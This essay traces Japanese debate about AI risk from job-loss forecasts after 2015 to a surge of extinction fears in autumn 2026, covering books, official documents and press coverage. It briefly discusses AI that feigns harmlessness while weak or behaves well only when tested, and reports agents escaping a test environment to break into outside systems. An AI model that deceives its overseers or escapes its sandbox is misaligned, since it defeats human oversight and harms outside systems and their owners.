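The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence published both the data income paper and the coexistence paper through its study groups. Eight years earlier, the society's ethics committee had almost unanimously rejected the idea that AI posed a risk of its own. Study groups don't speak for the society, but by 2024 researchers could discuss life after the singularity in them. On 1 September 2024 the Asahi, a national newspaper, also carried an article by Yamakawa on whether there was a way to coexist with "superintelligence". The headline put the word 超知能 in quotation marks, perhaps because it was still unfamiliar.

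Philosophers and social scientists had their own versions of this hope. In Kyoto University's notice for the book on becoming best friends with AI, Deguchi looks for an alternative to two familiar futures, in which AI either dominates people or is their slave. Kumon had treated AI as a change of civilization before Bostrom's book came out in Japanese. NIRA published Kumon (2017), *The Maturity of Modernity and the Emergence of a New Civilization* (近代の成熟と新文明の出現), that August as the first part of a work on human civilization and AI.

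### Two books from one publisher

The same tradition includes the book that Kodansha promoted in September 2026 with the promise that superintelligence would not wipe out humanity. It is almost certainly *AGI: How Will Intelligence Beyond the Human Transform Civilization?* (AGI 人間を超える知能は文明をいかに変容させるか), since the headline of Nakano's review repeats most of the subtitle and adds a question about what will be left for humans. According to the blurb, the book covers the basics of AGI, the future of civilization and a strategy for Japan. It is meant for decision-makers in every field and tries to devise "principles" by which AGI and people can coexist.

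The blurb presents redesigning civilization as the alternative to extinction, but preventing extinction might be the best reason for a redesign. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, excellent Japanese institutions would not protect Japan from an AI system built in California or China, so a national strategy for Japan would have to influence what other countries build.

On 24 October Kodansha promoted its introduction to AGI to people who find the idea of extinction silly. The book appears to be *Intelligence Explosion* (知能爆発), named after the runaway self-improvement that Bostrom feared. Its subtitle is a question about what will happen to humanity. Writing for Kodansha, the book's editor began with two events from the previous month. On 7 September the United Nations Human Rights Council heard a warning that the most advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. The next day a researcher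 at the American AI company Anthropic resigned, saying that the race to develop AI leads to extinction.

The editor clearly wanted readers to stop laughing at the idea. But Kodansha also called the book essential reading for "the ten years that will decide humanity's future", which implies that people can still affect the outcome. This is close to the view of bioshok3, who thought extinction was possible and worth preventing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can no longer affect the outcome once someone has built superintelligent AI.

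Kodansha had published its book denying that AI would cause human extinction only three days after the warning at the United Nations. In November it put both books in one e-book promotion, which the discount site softantenna (2026) listed under the slogan *Beyond the AI Boom* (AIブームの「その先」へ). The promotion also included machine learning textbooks and a history of the four-colour problem in mathematics.

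### Whether people would have time

Someone who fears extinction can agree with Yamakawa that superintelligence is coming and that coexistence would be the best result. The two disagree about whether anyone can design that coexistence before people lose the power to enforce it.

The hopeful case rests on a period in which people still have more power than AI. Early AGI would depend on power stations, chip factories and bank accounts that humans control. Governments could use that leverage to keep important decisions reversible and to make AI systems check one another. Societies already use laws and rival institutions to manage companies and armies far stronger than any individual, without having to know what anyone is thinking.

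But companies and armies consist of people, who need one another and can't think much faster than the officials watching them. People's leverage over AI would also shrink as machines took over the factories, and competition would push firms and governments to hand over control early. Worst of all, a system that was only pretending to be harmless would obey the rules for as long as it was weak, so its behaviour during that period would look the same as a safe system's.

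Japanese sceptics can object to both sides. Kurihara would point to autonomous weapons and students' dependence on chatbots, which need attention now. Nishigaki's objection applies most strongly to the idea of friendship with AI, because that idea invites the public to treat a company's product as a person. These are good reasons to be careful about how people use and describe AI, but they don't show that control is safe.

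Some evidence could narrow the disagreement. If automated research brought steady gains, with failures that engineers could find and repair, there would be more time for design than Bostrom feared. The pessimists' case would be stronger if abilities jumped suddenly, if safety methods that worked on one generation of systems failed on the next, or if systems behaved well only when they could tell someone was testing them.

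For the slow route, the test should instead be whether organisations that have handed decisions to AI can take them back without unacceptable losses. Japanese ministries, banks and hospitals could run this test themselves without building a frontier model.

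## How far the fear of extinction spread in Japan

For most of the decade after 2015, debate in Japan about the threat from AI focused on work. Extinction was a minor topic until September 2026, when a series of warnings from abroad led a national broadcaster to cover it on its news site.

### 2015 to 2022: a threat to jobs

Even discussion of the singularity was partly about jobs. *Singularity: Not Budging an Inch* (シンギュラリティ：微動だにせず), a short essay in the January magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan (2015), started from the prediction that AI would overtake the human brain within thirty years, and took this to mean that people would have nothing left to do. According to the essay, machines had already taken simple physical work and then repetitive mental work, and would take creative work next. Its answer was that two people eating the same fish taste different things and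 neither taste is better, so there is nothing for a machine to win. This responds to the fear of being useless, but not to Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent machine could cause human extinction.

The forecasts came next, and Kaneo Inoue of Seigakuin University collected the main ones in *Career Education for the AI Era* (AI時代を見据えたキャリア教育の考察, about 2018).

| Forecast | Figure for Japan | What it measures |
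|---|---|---|
| Nomura Research Institute and Oxford researchers, 2015 | 49 per cent of the workforce | People in jobs that AI or robots could do within 10 to 20 years |
| Economy ministry, April 2016 | 7.35 million jobs | Fall in employment by 2030 if Japan did nothing |
| Economy ministry, April 2016 | 1.61 million jobs | Fall in employment by 2030 if Japan reformed |
| McKinsey, 2017 | About 30 million jobs | Jobs that automation might take by 2030 |

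The 49 per cent figure makes a much better headline, but it doesn't contradict the ministry's figures. It describes what machines would be able to do, while the ministry's figures estimate how many jobs would actually be lost.

The ministry was worried about national decline. It feared that if foreign companies used AI to control the core of a business, Japanese firms would become their subcontractors and the well-paid work would leave the country. To prevent this, it wanted Japan to lead what it called the fourth industrial revolution, which meant having more AI sooner, almost the opposite of what someone who feared extinction would want.

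In August 2016 a government panel reviewing the school curriculum for the 2020s described public anxiety that AI would take people's jobs and make today's lessons useless. The panel mentioned the singularity in a footnote, after two forecasts about employment.

Kaneo Inoue repeated an old joke from a book by Thomas Davenport and Julia Kirby. Two friends meet a bear, and one of them doesn't have to outrun the bear, only the other friend. The bear stands for automation, and Davenport and Kirby were mocking the standard advice that workers should keep improving their skills. The joke also illustrates how the fear of losing jobs differs from the fear of extinction, since some workers can stay ahead of automation, but the danger in Bostrom's argument reaches everyone.

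Susumu Hayashi (2017) developed the economic fear most fully in *AI and the Future of Society* (AIと社会の未来), a paper for the government-backed economic institute RIETI that appeared in November 2017, the same month as the Japanese translation of *Superintelligence*. Hayashi, a Kyoto University historian and former software researcher, called his argument about inequality an AI threat theory.

Hayashi and two colleagues had interviewed people at American AI start-ups, nearly all of whom said their AI would strengthen human intelligence, not replace it. He concluded that practical AI would resemble a powered suit that a person wears, like the giant ones in the cartoon *Gundam*, rather than an independent robot like Astro Boy.

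Hayashi found this alarming because a person's ability has natural limits, since everybody ages and dies, but the suit has none, and rich people can buy a better one. An engineer with a hundred AI apprentices could take the work of a hundred factory workers. He blamed the loss of jobs on the people who own AI rather than on AI itself. He suggested sharing out AI as a form of capital, or capping the hours one person may work and counting the machines' hours towards the cap.

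Hayashi considered machines that replace people altogether but deliberately left them out of his paper, which covered the next ten or twenty years. He thought they would raise problems far too big for it. He granted that such machines might come eventually, but thought 2045 was too early. As evidence, he listed things that nobody had much idea how to make, including an AI that does mathematical research. Nine years later, OpenAI's system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics, and by 11 September 2026 ASCII.jp had published reports of progress on another.

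The fears of AI that Kurihara sorted in about 2021 did not include extinction, even though *Superintelligence* had been on sale in Japanese for more than three years. His abstract also mentions the use of AI to bring back the dead, which people had argued about since an AI version of the late singer Hibari Misora appeared at the end of 2019.

### 2023 to 2025: loss of control in official documents

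Officials had been writing about loss of control since before the translation, though usually only in passing. In April 2016 the G7's information ministers agreed to draw up international rules for AI research, to guard against both misuse and AI that goes out of control and harms people. Kaneo Inoue reported this in his last endnote. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence adopted ethical guidelines in 2017 that made its members responsible for keeping AI safe and under control. The guidelines do not mention extinction, an idea the society's ethics committee had dismissed the year before.

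After ChatGPT's release, Japan endorsed stronger language about AI risk in international agreements. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments accepted that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and that developers might fail to keep it in line with human intentions. Japan also chaired the G7 that year, when the group agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers. Under the code, developers should look for risks that include models copying themselves or training other models.

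Japan's domestic documents used milder language than the international ones. Its AI Safety Institute, set up by the government in February 2024, published a guide to evaluating AI systems that September. The guide has ten headings, including toxic output, misinformation, privacy and data quality, but none for loss of control. In May 2025 parliament passed an AI law whose main purpose is to promote the technology. The law names crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as possible harms, but sets no fines for companies that cause them. Courts and regulators already know how to deal with these harms, but not with loss of control. That may be why loss of control stayed in the international documents, which Japanese officials did not have to enforce.

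Some of the sceptics had moved further than the law. In about 2024, Kurihara published again in the communications ministry's journal, with *The Social Change That Coexistence of People and AI Will Bring* (人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容). He now thought that the age of tool AI was ending and that AI might one day make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. He also called for care to keep it from becoming uncontrollable. His abstract gives that warning half a sentence and disinformation several, but the warning is about the machines themselves, which he had compared to pocket calculators a few years earlier.

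The phrase "loss of control" can also mislead. The communications ministry's website has slides by Yasuo Deguchi, the Kyoto philosopher who hopes people and AI can be friends, called *The Proper Relationship between People and AI* (人とAIのあるべき関係). He describes AI as an "Oops-it's-here technology" and lists "uncontrollable evolution" as its first feature, by which he means that AI gains abilities faster than its developers expected. He concentrates on the danger of "human unemployment", in which people lose their jobs and then their sense of being irreplaceable, because they are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth. His argument is similar to that of the essay about the fish.

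Economists, too, were still writing about unemployment. The best known on this question is Tomohiro Inoue of Komazawa University, who predicted in 2016 that general AI would arrive around 2030 and put so many people out of work that the state would need to pay everyone a basic income. In *Will AI Unemployment Become Serious?* (AI失業は深刻化するか？, 2025), he disagreed with colleagues who expect any job losses to be local and temporary, as they were with the steam engine. He argued that AI, unlike the steam engine, becomes more like a person as it improves. He made the case again in 2026 in *How We Will Work in the Society of 2050* (2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方), slides for the communications ministry. One slide summarises the views of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic: general AI within a few years, the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, explosive growth and a society that isn't ready.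 It omits Amodei's warnings about much worse things than unemployment.

### The autumn of 2026

The two September warnings that Kodansha's editor later cited reached Japanese readers within days. On 9 September *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), the daily newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, reported the first, by the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, under the headline *AI: A Danger to Humanity's Survival* (AI 人類存亡の危険). Two days later it reported the second, a prediction by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon that superintelligence would cause human extinction by the end of the 2020s. That headline put both "superintelligence" and the extinction claim in quotation marks, as newspapers do with other people's opinions.

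TV Asahi (2026) went further on 15 September in *"AI Will Get Out of Control": The Brake Its Developers Have Begun to Press* (「AIが制御できなくなる」開発者たちが踏み始めたブレーキ). Its New York bureau chief described Bostrom's intelligence explosion in everyday language, as something already under way. The article also reported that OpenAI's agents had got out of a test environment in July and broken into outside systems, and that Amodei had said AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six months to a year.

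The bureau chief also acknowledged the race that had made bioshok3 think a halt unrealistic, and reported that President Trump was more worried about losing it to China. He or she still ended the article by arguing for slowing down now to gain time. That is much weaker than the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want, but it is a strong position for a mainstream broadcaster. Everyone in the story is foreign, and Japan's only role is as the audience.

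The same was true of other coverage that month. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition published a set of questions and answers on whether AI would destroy humanity, but the questions came from subscribers to the American edition, who had asked more than a half-hour event could cover. The Japanese editors evidently thought their own readers would want the answers, but this doesn't show that Japanese readers were asking the same questions.

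Politicians were slower than journalists, and the Communist Party is the clearest exception. On 1 October *Akahata*'s editorial, *AI and the Future of Humanity* (AIと人類の未来), argued that an international agreement to prevent the risks was urgent and that they could not be neglected even for a moment. Three weeks earlier the paper had only reported other people's alarm. The party also made a formal request to the government about AI development, but it is a small opposition party and can't do much by itself.

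The next day Hayakawa cut the price of the e-book of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from 2,640 yen to 99 yen for three days. ASCII.jp described this as an "emergency price cut" after several AI incidents had widened the debate about safety. Its notice began with a mock-solemn announcement that humanity was doomed and compared the title to a book of prophecy, then seriously recommended the book as an introduction to the subject. That mix of joking and concern was probably quite common.

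The 96 per cent discount is good evidence that Hayakawa saw an opportunity but weak evidence of what readers thought, because people buy many 99-yen books that they never open. The rest of the ASCII.jp page gives some idea of how extinction ranked against other AI topics. A story headed "AI could kill all of humanity" was seventh in its list of ten recommended articles, and one about video chat with AI characters was first. The AI book that the Asahi's column on books that are selling well picked out in November was Okanohara's *Humans and AI*, on what AI can and can't do.

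On 6 October the technology site WirelessWire (2026) published *AI Doom, "End-Times Fascism" and Living as an Apocaloptimist* (AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること). The essay begins with Daniel Roher, who directed the documentary *Navalny*. An apocaloptimist expects either the apocalypse or something wonderful and tries to stay cheerful. By then the fear was familiar enough in Japan for essayists to write about the people who had it.

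The most striking Japanese response came from Kyohei Mizutani, a former technical consultant at Google who now heads AI at a start-up. At the end of October he posted a long essay on X, written mainly for his wife. In the title he said that he was tired of thinking about the future of AI and had written down everything on his mind. By early December the post had more than 2.1 million impressions. Impressions count every time a post appears on a screen, including repeats for the same person, so far fewer people will have read it.

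Mizutani wrote in his Nikkei BOOK Plus column on 3 December that talk of AI wiping out humanity had sounded to him like a conspiracy theory, and he had paid it little attention. Then he read Yudkowsky and Soares, tried to answer that humanity would definitely not die out, and was shocked to find that he couldn't. Strictly speaking, this shouldn't have settled much, because hardly anyone can show that a disaster will definitely not happen, and a person who can't may still think it unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it will happen. Mizutani seems to have seen the difference, because he didn't say they had convinced him. When young readers told him that the essay had made them afraid of the future, he felt bad about it, and he chose five books for the column that he hoped would neither frighten people nor reassure them too much. He recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book to anyone who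 wanted to read only one.

### Why it took so long

A popular explanation for the delay is that Japanese people grew up with friendly robots. Hayashi's 2017 complaint that the Japanese media talked about AI as if it were Astro Boy, a complete being independent of humans, gives this some support. If he was right, the public already pictured a machine with purposes of its own, and liked it. But if that affection had kept people calm, it should have kept them calm in 2026 too, since it wouldn't have changed within a month. A program that breaks into another company's computers looks nothing like Astro Boy, which might explain the alarm, but neither did the software in Bostrom's book, so this difference doesn't explain the earlier lack of interest.

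Japan is also short of workers. Kaneo Inoue expected the workforce to shrink by nearly ten million within about fifteen years and thought AI would have to fill the gap on a large scale. He argued that, with enough retraining, the shortage of people and the shortage of jobs could largely cancel each other out. A labor shortage might well make a country less worried about AI, but it should ease worries about jobs most of all, and jobs were what Japanese writers worried about. The shortage also did not end in September 2026.

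Late translation and a lack of local advocates are more promising explanations, because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached Japan in April and the surge followed in the autumn. But the job-loss debate is a reason not to make too much of this. The mathematician Noriko Arai published *Computers Take Jobs* (コンピュータが仕事を奪う) in 2010, a year before the American best-seller on the subject, so the Japanese had the argument early, in their own language, from a well-known scholar at home. Arai told Hayashi that the book drew so little notice that she started a project to build an AI that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. Fear of job loss spread only with the AI boom, when the Oxford and Nomura estimates arrived.

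The autumn of 2026 followed the same pattern. For five months after the translation came out, reviewers could still treat the question as settled. As late as 1 August, in Ide's review of Narayanan and Kapoor, the question of whether AI would rule people came last, after copyright, hackers and lost jobs, and the headline promised a clear answer to it. News from Geneva and California then changed the mood. Mizutani, the closest to a new local advocate, appeared only after that and spread the fear further than it would otherwise have gone.

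Hayashi had his own explanation for what he called Japan's "lukewarm reaction" to the threat to jobs. His research project had surveyed people in Japan on how technology would affect work, and by far the most common answer was that they couldn't say either way. He suspected that they had too little contact with the technology to feel threatened, because Japanese workplaces used computers less than American ones did. The survey is weaker evidence for this than it looks, since Japanese respondents tend to choose the middle option whatever the subject, and it was about work, not extinction. But his explanation fits 2026 fairly well. By then AI was part of ordinary life, and Mizutani thought a series of cyberattacks had helped convince his readers that AI was more serious than they had supposed.

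But contact with the technology can't be enough by itself. Matsuo's committee knew more about AI than almost anybody in Japan, and nearly all its members dismissed the danger. Mizutani worked in the industry and thought the idea was a conspiracy theory until he read a translated book. The incidents came after the book for him, but many of the people who shared his essay were probably alarmed by the incidents first and then found in it an explanation of why they might matter. If so, their interest will fade in a year without such incidents, unless enough of them have read the book and got stuck where he did.
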